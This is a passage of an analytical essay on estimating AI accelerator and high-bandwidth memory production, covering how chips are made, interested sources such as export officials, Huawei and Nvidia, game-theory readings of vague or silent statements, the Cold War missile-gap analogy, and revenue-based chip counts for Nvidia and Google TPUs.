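# Estimating AI accelerator and memory production from sources with strategic interests

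## What has to be counted, and how an AI accelerator is made

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors built to train and run AI models. The number of accelerators limits how much AI anyone can train or run, as does the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. No public body counts either. The available figures come from chip sellers, officials who run export controls and analysts who sell research, and they can differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*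 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from a semiconductor research firm, put the year's figure at 805,000.

Some of that fourfold gap may be error or wishful thinking, and some may come from counting different things. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", while Patel and colleagues describe their number as both production and units shipped in the same sentence. Capacity is a ceiling, so the two claims cannot both be true if they concern the same chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) suggests that they may concern different chips, because Kessler's number perhaps covers only chips that come entirely from China's own supply chain, and Huawei was also using imported parts. Following a chip through the factory shows why this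 distinction can matter so much.

### From wafer to data centre

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, points out that the industry uses "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon or the complete packaged device. The single piece is also called a die, so "chip" can be reserved for the finished package.

Nvidia's B200, for example, began shipping in late 2024. It starts as a 12-inch silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that holds roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity. TSMC prints the processor circuits on the wafer, and after testing and cutting, each wafer gives dozens of usable dies. Epoch AI estimates that the yield, the share of dies that work, is 50 to 85% for advanced processes. Yield falls as dies get bigger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate that gives a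 70% yield for small phone dies (137 mm²) would give only 12% for 800 mm² dies. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so the B200 joins two large dies.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM by stacking memory dies on top of one another. A B200 uses eight of these stacks. TSMC places the stacks and the two processor dies side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with very dense copper wiring, which lets data pass between them quickly. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). When a package fails, the dies and memory already attached to it are scrapped too, so even a low failure rate wastes good parts from both earlier steps.

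A packaged chip has to be mounted on a board and built into a server before anyone can train a model on it. B200s mostly go into racks of 72, with one Nvidia central processor for every two GPUs. Dell and Supermicro assemble many of Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia may book the revenue when it sells to such a firm, before any data centre has the hardware. Installation takes more time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to earning money, and by the end of that year it spoke of weeks. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI could attribute at the end of 2025.

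Other accelerators are made in a similar way by different companies. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which handles the orders at TSMC. Huawei's dies come from SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, and from a stock that TSMC made before tighter export controls cut off the supply. Its memory has come largely from Samsung, and CXMT, China's main memory maker, is the hoped-for replacement. China also has large packaging firms, including JCET and Tongfu.

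Most of the companies in Nvidia's supply chain publish accounts, but these rarely include the figures estimators need. TSMC reports wafer revenue by process generation every quarter, but Epoch AI had to get TSMC's packaging capacity from analysts. SK Hynix and Micron disclose HBM revenue only piecemeal. Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue separately, but AMD, its nearest rival among firms that sell accelerators on the open market, combines accelerator revenue with revenue from ordinary server processors. Google doesn't publish TPU volumes, so estimators infer them from Broadcom's accounts.

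Among Chinese companies, SMIC is listed and publishes its results, and SemiAnalysis reported that CXMT was preparing to list in 2026. Huawei is not listed, and Epoch AI bases its Ascend figures on the work of outside analysts. One of the more helpful disclosures anywhere comes from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, whose 2025 annual report states how many units it produced and how many it sold.

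### Seven quantities that pass for "output"

Suppose a plant can begin 1,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for 60 dies and half of them work. A chip needs two dies, and nine packages in ten survive packaging. The plant runs a little below full load, some wafers are still on the line at the end of December, and memory turns out to be scarce. Leaving aside whatever was in the pipeline on 1 January, its year might look like this:

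| Quantity | What it counts | The invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | What the plant could process at full load | 12,000 wafers, enough for 162,000 chips |
| Wafers started | Wafers that it begins | 10,000 |
| Dies made | Working dies from the 9,000 wafers that it finishes | 270,000 |
| Chips packaged | Working packages, with memory for only 100,000 attempts | 90,000 |
| Chips shipped | Packages that reach a buyer | 80,000 |
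| Chips installed | Packages that start work in a data centre | 65,000 |
| Total stock | Chips running at year's end: 200,000 old ones, plus 65,000, less 10,000 retired | 255,000 |

If asked how many chips the plant "made", its engineers could say 162,000, an analyst who halves the number of dies could say 135,000, and its accountants could say 80,000. All three answers are honest, but the highest is about twice the lowest.

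Nearly every row has a real example in the industry. Capacity figures, for instance, usually describe the end of a year. Analysts estimate that TSMC's CoWoS lines could process 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Multiplying the midpoint of the later range by twelve gives a 2025 capacity of 840,000 wafers, but if capacity rose steadily between the two dates, the total was about 650,000.

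The crudest mistakes come from counting dies as finished chips. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200). He was counting dies, two to a package, so Epoch AI records 3 million. Halving the die count does not always work, because Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one die and its 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated that the 2.9 million dies Huawei had from TSMC would make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million chips. That total is an upper limit, because a die also needs memory to become a finished accelerator. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's dies alone to be enough for a million 910Cs in 2025, but still forecast far fewer finished ones because of a shortage of HBM.

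Finished chips can also fail to reach a buyer. In April 2025, the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI estimates that this represented 600,000 to 700,000 chips. It also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, a stronger model, in inventory at the end of 2025. Making these chips used wafers, memory and packaging capacity, but a count based on sales revenue would miss them.

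The delay between making wafers and selling the chips also complicates the count. In its detailed model, Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer (the wafer that holds the processor dies) is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before the sale. A shorter Epoch AI analysis assumes that the logic dies are made sixteen weeks before shipment. On either assumption, many of the chips that a company sells in the first quarter come from wafers made the previous year. When production is growing quickly, comparing wafers and chips by calendar year will therefore make the factories look less productive than they are.

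### Stock and flow

Six of the seven quantities are flows, measured per month or per year. The seventh, the total stock, is the amount accumulated by a given date, and it is the quantity that matters for how much AI the world can run today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing capacity against Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at about 20 million at the end of 2025. The estimates probably differ more because of their dates than because Epoch AI changed its view, since the earlier one used Nvidia data that ran only to October 2025.

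Those 20 million had been sold, but how many were running is less certain. If installation takes one quarter, the operating stock at the end of 2025 was the stock sold by the end of September, about 16 million; if it takes two quarters, the operating stock was about 12 million. Uncertainty about installation time therefore changes the estimate by about 4 million, even if the production figures are exact.

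Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the public database behind these totals, does not subtract chips that owners have retired. This probably does little harm for now, because the stock roughly tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. With so much of the stock this new, an error in the latest year's production carries over almost fully into the total.

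The right quantity to count depends on the question. Investors care about shipments, because shipments bring in revenue. An official who wants to know whether export controls are holding Huawei back needs the number of working packages, and preferably the origin of their dies and memory. A US licensing policy for H200 exports to China requires evidence that the exports will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. Providing it means converting chips back into wafers, memory and packaging, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains. Forecasters of AI progress want to know the running stock and who uses it, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats existence, ownership and use separately.

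### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips only makes sense if they are alike, and they are not. The usual remedy is to express everything in H100s, the H100 being the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means a chip's rated number of arithmetic operations per second, normally with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

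Huawei's chips, by contrast, each count as less than one H100. The H100's speed is stated in an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) that the 910C does not natively support, so Epoch AI compares the two chips at 16 bits, where the H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) puts the 910C at up to 800 trillion. At that speed a 910C is worth 0.81 of an H100 (800/989), and 600,000 of them come to about 485,000 H100-equivalents. The older 910B, at a commonly quoted 320 trillion, is worth 0.32 of an H100, so 200,000 of them add about 65,000. The total is roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents for 800,000 chips. You and colleagues use the same round numbers of chips but allow for uncertainty in the counts and for conflicting speed ratings. They estimate 530,000 and give a 90% chance that the true value lies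 between 450,000 and 620,000.

The unit is convenient but leaves out a good deal, most obviously memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Huawei sells its Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor die, so both count as about half an H100. But one moves 1.6 terabytes a second and the other 4, which makes them perform very differently on work that consists mostly of reading a model out of memory. The choice of unit can also change the comparison between whole companies. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, it would produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2028, but 3.2% of its memory bandwidth.

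Large models also run on many chips at once, and the H100-equivalent does not account for the links between them. Each Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips at 400 gigabytes a second each. Which system is better depends on the job, so peak chip speed is not enough to compare them.

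Software can matter more than either. On the same Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 units of text per second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, a nearly fivefold difference that the H100-equivalent rating doesn't capture. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so converting its chips to H100-equivalents probably overstates their performance. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

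## Judging what each source gains by a wrong figure

Most people who publish figures for accelerator output want something from their readers, such as an order, a licence, a bigger budget or a tighter rule. That doesn't make their figures false, and an estimator who threw out every interested source would have almost nothing left. It is more useful to put the same four questions to every figure:

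1. What did the source observe?
2. Which way does its interest pull?
3. What would a false statement cost it?
4. From whom did it get the number?

### The four questions at work

Cambricon knows how many units it received from its manufacturer and how many it sold. Its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 made and 117,436 sold. These counts cover all of the company's products, so Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for use outside data centres and estimates that Cambricon sold roughly 110,000 accelerators. According to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, Kessler introduced his figure of 200,000 for Huawei with the words "our assessment", which suggests that his department, unlike Cambricon, inferred the number from other evidence and did not count chips.

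Knowing which decision a figure could affect helps show whether a source gains from a high or a low one. US export rules contain a test called foreign availability, under which the Commerce Secretary can find a control ineffective because a comparable foreign product is available in sufficient quantity. A high estimate of Huawei's Ascend output therefore supports letting Nvidia sell to China, and a low one supports restricting those sales. Shortly before the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, IFP, a US policy institute, urged the government to stop a shipment of 1.3 million H20s. It also argued that Huawei had parts for only about a million 910Cs and so could not meet the "sufficient quantities" test. This estimate supports IFP's recommendation, which is a good reason to check it against other sources but not a reason to discard it.

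A company can risk much more by lying in one statement than in another. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a firm showing an investor an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by its bankers and an impressive demonstration of its technology. An auditor has checked the financial statement, and false accounts can lead to prosecution. The forecast can turn out wrong without anyone having lied. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts claims that anyone can fake without consequence at one end of a range and claims that nobody can fake at the other. Most statements about chips fall in between. For example, anyone could compare Jensen Huang's Blackwell count, which works out at 3 million GPUs, with Nvidia's reported revenue. Epoch AI did so and got about 2.5 million. That gap is noticeable, but a claim of 10 million would have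 clearly conflicted with the reported revenue.

Asking the fourth question often leaves fewer independent estimates. Bloomberg Law, Wccftech and several other outlets carried the 200,000 figure, and all of them took it from Kessler's testimony. Epoch AI's count of 910Cs relies mostly on SemiAnalysis, so the figure of about 600,000 that appears in both is a single estimate. Bank estimates are harder to trace because analysts rarely publish the models behind them, and outsiders can't tell whether two banks asked the same supplier.

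The table gives the usual answers for eight kinds of source. The entries are starting points, and a particular statement may differ.

| Source | What it can observe | Where its interest pulls | What a false figure costs it | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited filings | Revenue, inventory, occasionally units | Towards growth; weak products may disappear into larger categories | A lot: auditors, regulators and shareholders can all act | The company's own books |
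| Executives' remarks | The same books, plus orders | Up for their own products; for rivals, whatever suits the policy they want | Something if filings can contradict it, almost nothing for an opinion | Internal data, often rounded |
| Huawei's public roadmaps | Its own designs and plans | Up for customers; quiet about volumes and suppliers | Customers' trust if a chip is late or slow | Huawei's planners |
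| Officials who administer export controls | Licences, intelligence, companies' reports | Down to show that controls work, up to win money or tighter rules | A lot for a deliberate lie to Congress, little for a mistaken assessment | Often undisclosed |
| Investment banks | Accounts, meetings with managers, suppliers' remarks | Towards growth at firms whose shares or deals earn them fees | Standing with clients | Suppliers, managers and sometimes each other |
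| Paid research firms such as SemiAnalysis | Industry contacts, trade data, accounts | Towards striking detail, and at times towards a policy they favour | Subscribers, if anyone proves the error | Unnamed contacts and their own models |
| Press leaks | Whatever one insider saw | Wherever the leaker wants | Almost nothing for the leaker, more for the outlet | One or two people |
| Policy institutes | Mostly published material | Towards the number that supports the recommendation | Some reputation | Banks, research firms and the press |

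Policy institutes tend to be open about their purpose. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), a witness for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) began testimony to a House committee by promising to dispel "myths" that were leading US policymakers down a losing path. Any figure in such testimony is there to support a conclusion the witness had already reached.

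SemiAnalysis is a more difficult case because it does original work and also argues for a policy. Patel and colleagues call the official 200,000 "significantly off the mark", and they want Washington to tighten its controls on memory and on the machines that make it. Both high and low numbers can support that aim. A large stock of TSMC dies shows that the old controls leaked, while a shortage of HBM shows that the remaining controls work and deserve defending. They report both. They may well be right about both, but each finding suits them, so each needs support from someone with a different stake. They also open by saying they expect Huawei "to be able to make millions of chips this year", but then put production at 805,000.

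### One speaker, several audiences

Huawei wants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to believe that it can deliver, since a cloud company will not rebuild its software around a chip that may never arrive in quantity. It presumably wants US officials to think that it is struggling, because looking strong invites new restrictions. Even that is debatable, since officials who became convinced that the controls had failed completely might drop them, and then looking strong would help Huawei in Washington too. An estimator therefore cannot assume that Huawei always exaggerates, and has to work out whom it was addressing, what it wanted from them and whether others were listening.

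A public roadmap reaches every audience at once. Huawei's gives product names, dates and speeds, which buyers can check when the chips arrive. Volumes tend to come out through other channels. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives a 2026 target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, but only as a number Huawei "is said to be" aiming for. Farrell and Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make a speaker more or less believable. A company that would exaggerate to customers in private may hold back in public if regulators are listening, but it may also decide to say nothing useful to either audience.

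Nvidia's statements about China show the same mixture. In a 2026 podcast interview, Huang said that his company had "dropped to zero" there and that US export policy had "already largely backfired". He was speaking to a policy audience in Washington, where the case for looser rules is stronger if Chinese firms seem to be taking over the market. Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026 states that the company is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and assumes no data-centre computing revenue from it. The filing carries legal risk, and it agrees with Huang about Nvidia's own sales, so the figure of zero is probably close to correct. But it is poor evidence of Huawei's strength, because US and Chinese rules would have reduced Nvidia's share to zero however few chips Huawei made. Tom's Hardware reports that the H200 had US licences and Chinese orders but no units had shipped,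 because Washington required customers to use the chips inside China and Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

US officials both played up and played down China's progress within a week. On 10 June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, said that China was only three to six months behind the United States in AI. Two days later Kessler, who was in charge of export controls, gave Congress his low figure for Huawei. He was answering lawmakers who, Bloomberg Law reported, worried that China was gaining ground in advanced chips, and a low figure was reassuring. But he added that it was "critical for us not to have a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly. Kessler could use the low figure to defend his department's record and the warning to defend its future budget and powers.

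An official's incentive to favor a high or low figure can also change within weeks, even if production doesn't. When Kessler spoke, the US was restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and a low estimate of Huawei's output made that policy look sensible. Later that summer, the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China. A high estimate then became more convenient because it implied that China would get its chips anyway.

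### Reading vagueness

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such statements can carry some information, as long as the speaker and the listener want roughly similar things.

Suppose Huawei knows how many chips it will make next year, while a customer knows only that every number from zero to a million is equally likely. The customer wants an accurate estimate. Huawei wants the customer to expect 100,000 more chips than it will make, but not many more, because it would lose future orders by breaking its promises. If the customer believed exact figures, Huawei would add 100,000 to each. The customer would learn to subtract 100,000, Huawei would add more, and soon the customer would learn nothing from an exact figure.

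Huawei can still credibly say "low" or "high". Suppose "low" means fewer than 300,000 chips and "high" means more, so the customer's best guesses are the midpoints, 150,000 and 650,000. If the true figure is 200,000, Huawei would like the customer to believe 300,000. That is closer to the lower guess, so Huawei does best by truthfully saying "low". The boundary has to be 300,000 because at that figure Huawei would like the customer to believe 400,000, which is equally far from both guesses.

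Lecture notes by the MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky, *Lecture 4* (2024), give the general rule that, when every possible figure is equally likely, each range is wider than the one below it by four times the speaker's bias. In the example, the bias is 100,000 and the ranges are 300,000 and 700,000 wide. If Huawei wanted to exaggerate by only 50,000, there could be three ranges, with boundaries at about 133,000 and 467,000. If it wanted to exaggerate by 250,000 or more, there would be only one range, and the customer would learn nothing from its statement. A listener also learns nothing from a speaker who always wants them to believe the highest possible number.

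A speaker with a stake in the figure may not be evading the question by being vague, because "much higher than last year" may be the most they can credibly say. If nobody can check an exact number from the same speaker, it deserves error bars just as wide. The ranges also get wider in the direction of the bias, so when a speaker likes to exaggerate, their large claims are consistent with a wide range of true values and their small claims with a fairly narrow one.

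This is why statements against interest get extra weight. In Wolitzky's terms, a speaker with an upward bias can credibly "confess" to being at the very bottom. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. They conclude that memory is China's bottleneck. The request is better evidence than a speech would be, because a negotiator who asks for one thing has less left to bargain with for others. But negotiators also ask for what they think they can get, and Beijing may have left out lithography because it expected a refusal.

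A statement that sounds like an admission of weakness can also help a company sell its products. If Huawei told buyers that it could not fill all its orders, for example, the shortage could help it charge more. Tom's Hardware reports that prices for the 950PR rose by about 20% on strong demand. Analysts should check whether such a statement really hurt whoever made it before giving it extra weight.

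### Reading silence

When a source's claims can be checked, readers can also learn from its silence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it. Suppose a listed chip designer can publish an audited count of the chips it has sold. Investors know it has the count and think 200,000, 400,000, 600,000 and 800,000 equally likely. If the company kept quiet whatever the number was, they would assume the average, 500,000. A company that had sold 600,000 or 800,000 would therefore gain by publishing. Silence would then point to 200,000 or 400,000, an average of 300,000, so a company that had sold 400,000 would publish too. Only a company that had sold 200,000 gains nothing by publishing, so investors can read silence as 200,000. Economists call this unravelling.

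Intel's Gaudi accelerators fit the pattern well. In 2024 Intel missed its $500 million sales target for them. Late that year it forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025. Epoch AI found no separately reported Gaudi revenue after that, and in mid-2025 Intel disclosed that it had written off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory. Intel knew what it had sold, and investors would have welcomed a good number, so it was reasonable to take its silence as bad news even before the write-off.

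Vague claims call for the same suspicion if someone can check them. AMD said that revenue from its Instinct accelerators exceeded $5 billion in 2024. AMD would have had a strong reason to say so if the total had been $6 billion, so Epoch AI's use of about $5 billion is sensible. "More than" usually means slightly more when the number can be checked, but readers can infer very little from the phrase otherwise.

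Huawei's silence about its output is not evidence that the output is low. Huawei surely knows the number, but it publishes no audited count that outsiders could trust, and a high figure that impressed customers would also alarm US officials. We would therefore expect it to stay silent whether output was high or low.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a firm can also stay silent if outsiders do not know whether it has the information. Suppose a US official asks a memory maker how many of the HBM stacks it sold through distributors ended up in Chinese accelerators. The maker wants the answer to be low. The official again considers 200,000, 400,000, 600,000 and 800,000 equally likely, and thinks there is an even chance that the maker has traced its stacks. The maker will show its records if it finds 200,000 or 400,000, but if it finds 600,000 or 800,000 it can keep quiet and pass for a company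 that never looked. If the official hears nothing, her best estimate is about 567,000. If she knew that the maker had the answer, she would infer 800,000 from its silence.

Before inferring anything from a company's silence, an estimator should find out whether the company is sure to have the figure. Nvidia must know how many GPUs it ships, but it may not know where a reseller's customers install them. A rule requiring sellers to trace their chips would make their silence more informative, even if it didn't require them to publish anything.

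### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 the United States tried to count Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the agencies doing the counting had interests of their own. The country had already made an embarrassing mistake in counting Soviet bombers. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten bombers seem to have passed the reviewing stand repeatedly, in different formations, at a Soviet flypast in 1955. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40.

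Missile production was even harder to estimate, because American analysts could monitor Soviet test flights but had almost no evidence of production or deployment. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles. He gained by looking strong and could make the claim whether or not it was true, yet a CIA paper that June accepted it as fact (Parkinson and Potter, *Closing the Missile Gap*, 1975). Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the national estimates, wrote in 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers on such evidence, but felt the threat was so serious that "we do not have the option". His note is preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

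The table below shows how forecasts of the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1961 changed. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Those in the last row come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate that the State Department's Office of the Historian later published.

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
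|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the joint range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | No separate figure |

Later analysis put the true number in mid-1961 at four.

The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force ran the bomber bases that a large Soviet force would threaten, and its generals were publicly attacking President Eisenhower's defence policy as too weak. Under the Air Force's forecast, the Soviets had a good chance of crippling those bases by mid-1961. The Army and Navy's low forecast implied a threat only to cities, which presumably weakened the Air Force's claim on money that all three services wanted. The Air Force also did not at first share its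 list of suspected launch sites with the committee reviewing the evidence. The committee examined about 95 possible locations and could confirm only the known test range.

The absence of launch sites did not settle the argument, because spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union and the Air Force could say that the missiles were somewhere else. CIA analysts tried to test this claim. Working from American experience, they calculated that 500 missiles might take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They could not explain why nobody had seen any sign of such an effort, but they did not cut their estimate. Dwayne Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force generals could go on arguing the worst case for as long as the uncertainty lasted.

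Satellite photographs discredited the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The first usable ones came in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 better images had identified two missile complexes under construction and ruled out many suspected sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also reported that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme when hardly any of it existed. The Air Force still dissented from the September estimate, which explained that the Soviets had probably decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missile, the SS-6, and wait for a better one.

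The services' interests explain fairly well whose forecasts were higher and whose were lower, but not why all of them were too high. All the agencies had seen the SS-6 fly successfully and assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. That shared assumption caused more error than the bias of any one service. Averaging the rival forecasts of August 1960 would have cancelled some of the bias but still given 133 launchers.

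## Working from company revenue to chip counts

Satellite photographs settled the missile argument because they did not depend on any service's opinion. Nobody can photograph the world's AI accelerators in the same way, but listed companies publish audited revenue. To convert that revenue into chip counts, an estimator needs prices, which sellers seldom publish.

The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It first covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch AI later added Cambricon. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the estimates for Nvidia, AMD and Google start from revenue, while those for Cambricon combine revenue with published unit totals. The Amazon estimates rely mainly on a number that Amazon disclosed. Epoch AI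 leaves out smaller designers, which it thinks account for less than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. The top of a typical 90% interval is about twice the bottom, and Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures.

### One Nvidia quarter

For each model of chip in each quarter, the calculation is:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of sales ÷ average selling price

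Nvidia reports revenue from its data-centre division every quarter and splits it into Compute and Networking. Epoch AI excludes Networking because it covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute made up 82 to 89% of the division's revenue in the fiscal years for which Nvidia gives the split. Software and cloud rental accounted for only about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in Compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99% of Compute revenue as hardware.

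Nvidia does not regularly report revenue by model, but its executives often give strong hints when they present the results. Their hints were unusually specific for the quarter from February to April 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, which Epoch AI estimates was about 13% of Compute revenue. Total Compute revenue was therefore roughly $35 billion, or $34 billion after subtracting 3% for software and cloud. Nvidia also said that Blackwell, then mostly the B200, made up "nearly 70%" of Compute revenue. At 70%, Blackwell earned $23.8 billion, which, together with the H20 sales, leaves $5.6 billion for the older H100 and H200.

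Dividing these amounts by Epoch AI's price ranges gives the following counts. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range.

| Model | Revenue | Price range | Chips at the highest price | Chips at the middle price | Chips at the lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $23.8 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 567,000 | 640,000 | 721,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 187,000 | 219,000 | 255,000 |
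| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 354,000 | 404,000 | 460,000 |
| Total | $34.0 billion | | 1.11 million | 1.26 million | 1.44 million |

The highest total is 30% above the lowest, even though the revenue is undisputed. The totals reach those extremes only if all three prices are wrong in the same direction. This could happen if one mistake affects them all, such as a poor allowance for the cost of servers.

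The H20 brought in less than a seventh of the revenue but accounted for almost a third of the chips. Dividing the whole $34 billion by the price of a B200 would give about 910,000 chips and undercount the total by more than a quarter. Nvidia's remarks made the split between products fairly clear for this quarter. Epoch AI has to guess more for other quarters, for example about how Blackwell sales in mid-2025 divided between the B200 and the more expensive B300.

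The last step is to assign the chips to calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal quarter ended in late April, so about two thirds of it belongs to the first calendar quarter and one third to the second. Epoch AI interpolates between the quarters. The simplest interpolation, an even spread, would put about 840,000 of the 1.26 million chips before the end of March and 420,000 in April. It would also put about 135,000 H20s in April, which is probably too many because the United States restricted them that month. Such errors matter when studying the effect of a particular rule, but much less over a full year, since most of the chips taken from one quarter are counted in the next.

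### Where the prices come from

Prices are the weakest part of the Nvidia estimate. Nvidia's last flagship AI product with an official list price may have been a server from 2020. For the H100 in 2024, CNBC reported that analysts put the price between $25,000 and $40,000. SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. Public listings for H100 servers came to about $35,000 per GPU.

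These figures differ partly because they cover different products. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost about $24,000 each, and the complete server about $34,000 per GPU. A billion dollars of revenue therefore means about 42,000 chips if Nvidia sold only the GPUs and 29,000 if it sold whole servers. According to a 2023 estimate, servers that Nvidia packaged itself brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue, so Epoch AI adds only a little to the price of the bare chip.

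Blackwell's price per GPU is harder to estimate because of its 72-GPU racks. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but Nvidia books part of that as Networking revenue. If that part is 18%, which was Networking's share of the whole division's revenue in one recent quarter, Compute revenue is $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU. HSBC's estimate was much lower, at $2.6 million a rack. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU and then extended the range to $33,000 to $42,000, calling this "a somewhat unprincipled widening". The width of the range is a judgement, because nobody has a sample of invoices from which to calculate a proper interval.

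An estimator can also adjust prices until the chip count matches a published figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch raised its H100 and H200 prices slightly after a corrected count exceeded Nvidia's own disclosure. The disclosure is therefore no longer a fully independent check on those prices.

### Google's TPU

Google's accounts contain no revenue from selling TPUs in 2024 or 2025 because Google used the chips itself or rented them out. The estimate therefore has to start from Broadcom's accounts.

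Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Its managers have said that custom accelerators make up 65 to 70% of its AI chip revenue, and networking chips the rest. At 65%, accelerator revenue was $13 billion. Epoch AI then needs to estimate Google's share. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Meta and Google were the two main customers for custom accelerators, so Epoch AI subtracted Meta's spending from Broadcom's $8–8.5 billion of accelerator revenue that year, which left $7–7.5 billion for Google.

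The evidence for 2025 is weaker. Google's total capital spending rose by about 75%, and if its TPU purchases rose as fast, they reached $12–13 billion. Analysts' figures for Google's share imply about $12 billion, and their direct estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion. The agreement is reassuring, but the first estimate assumes that Google's TPU spending grew at the same rate as its other capital spending, including buildings.

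The price per chip also has to come from a calculation. Epoch AI builds a bill of materials, the summed cost of the processor die, the HBM, the packaging, and the board and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price that remains after production costs:

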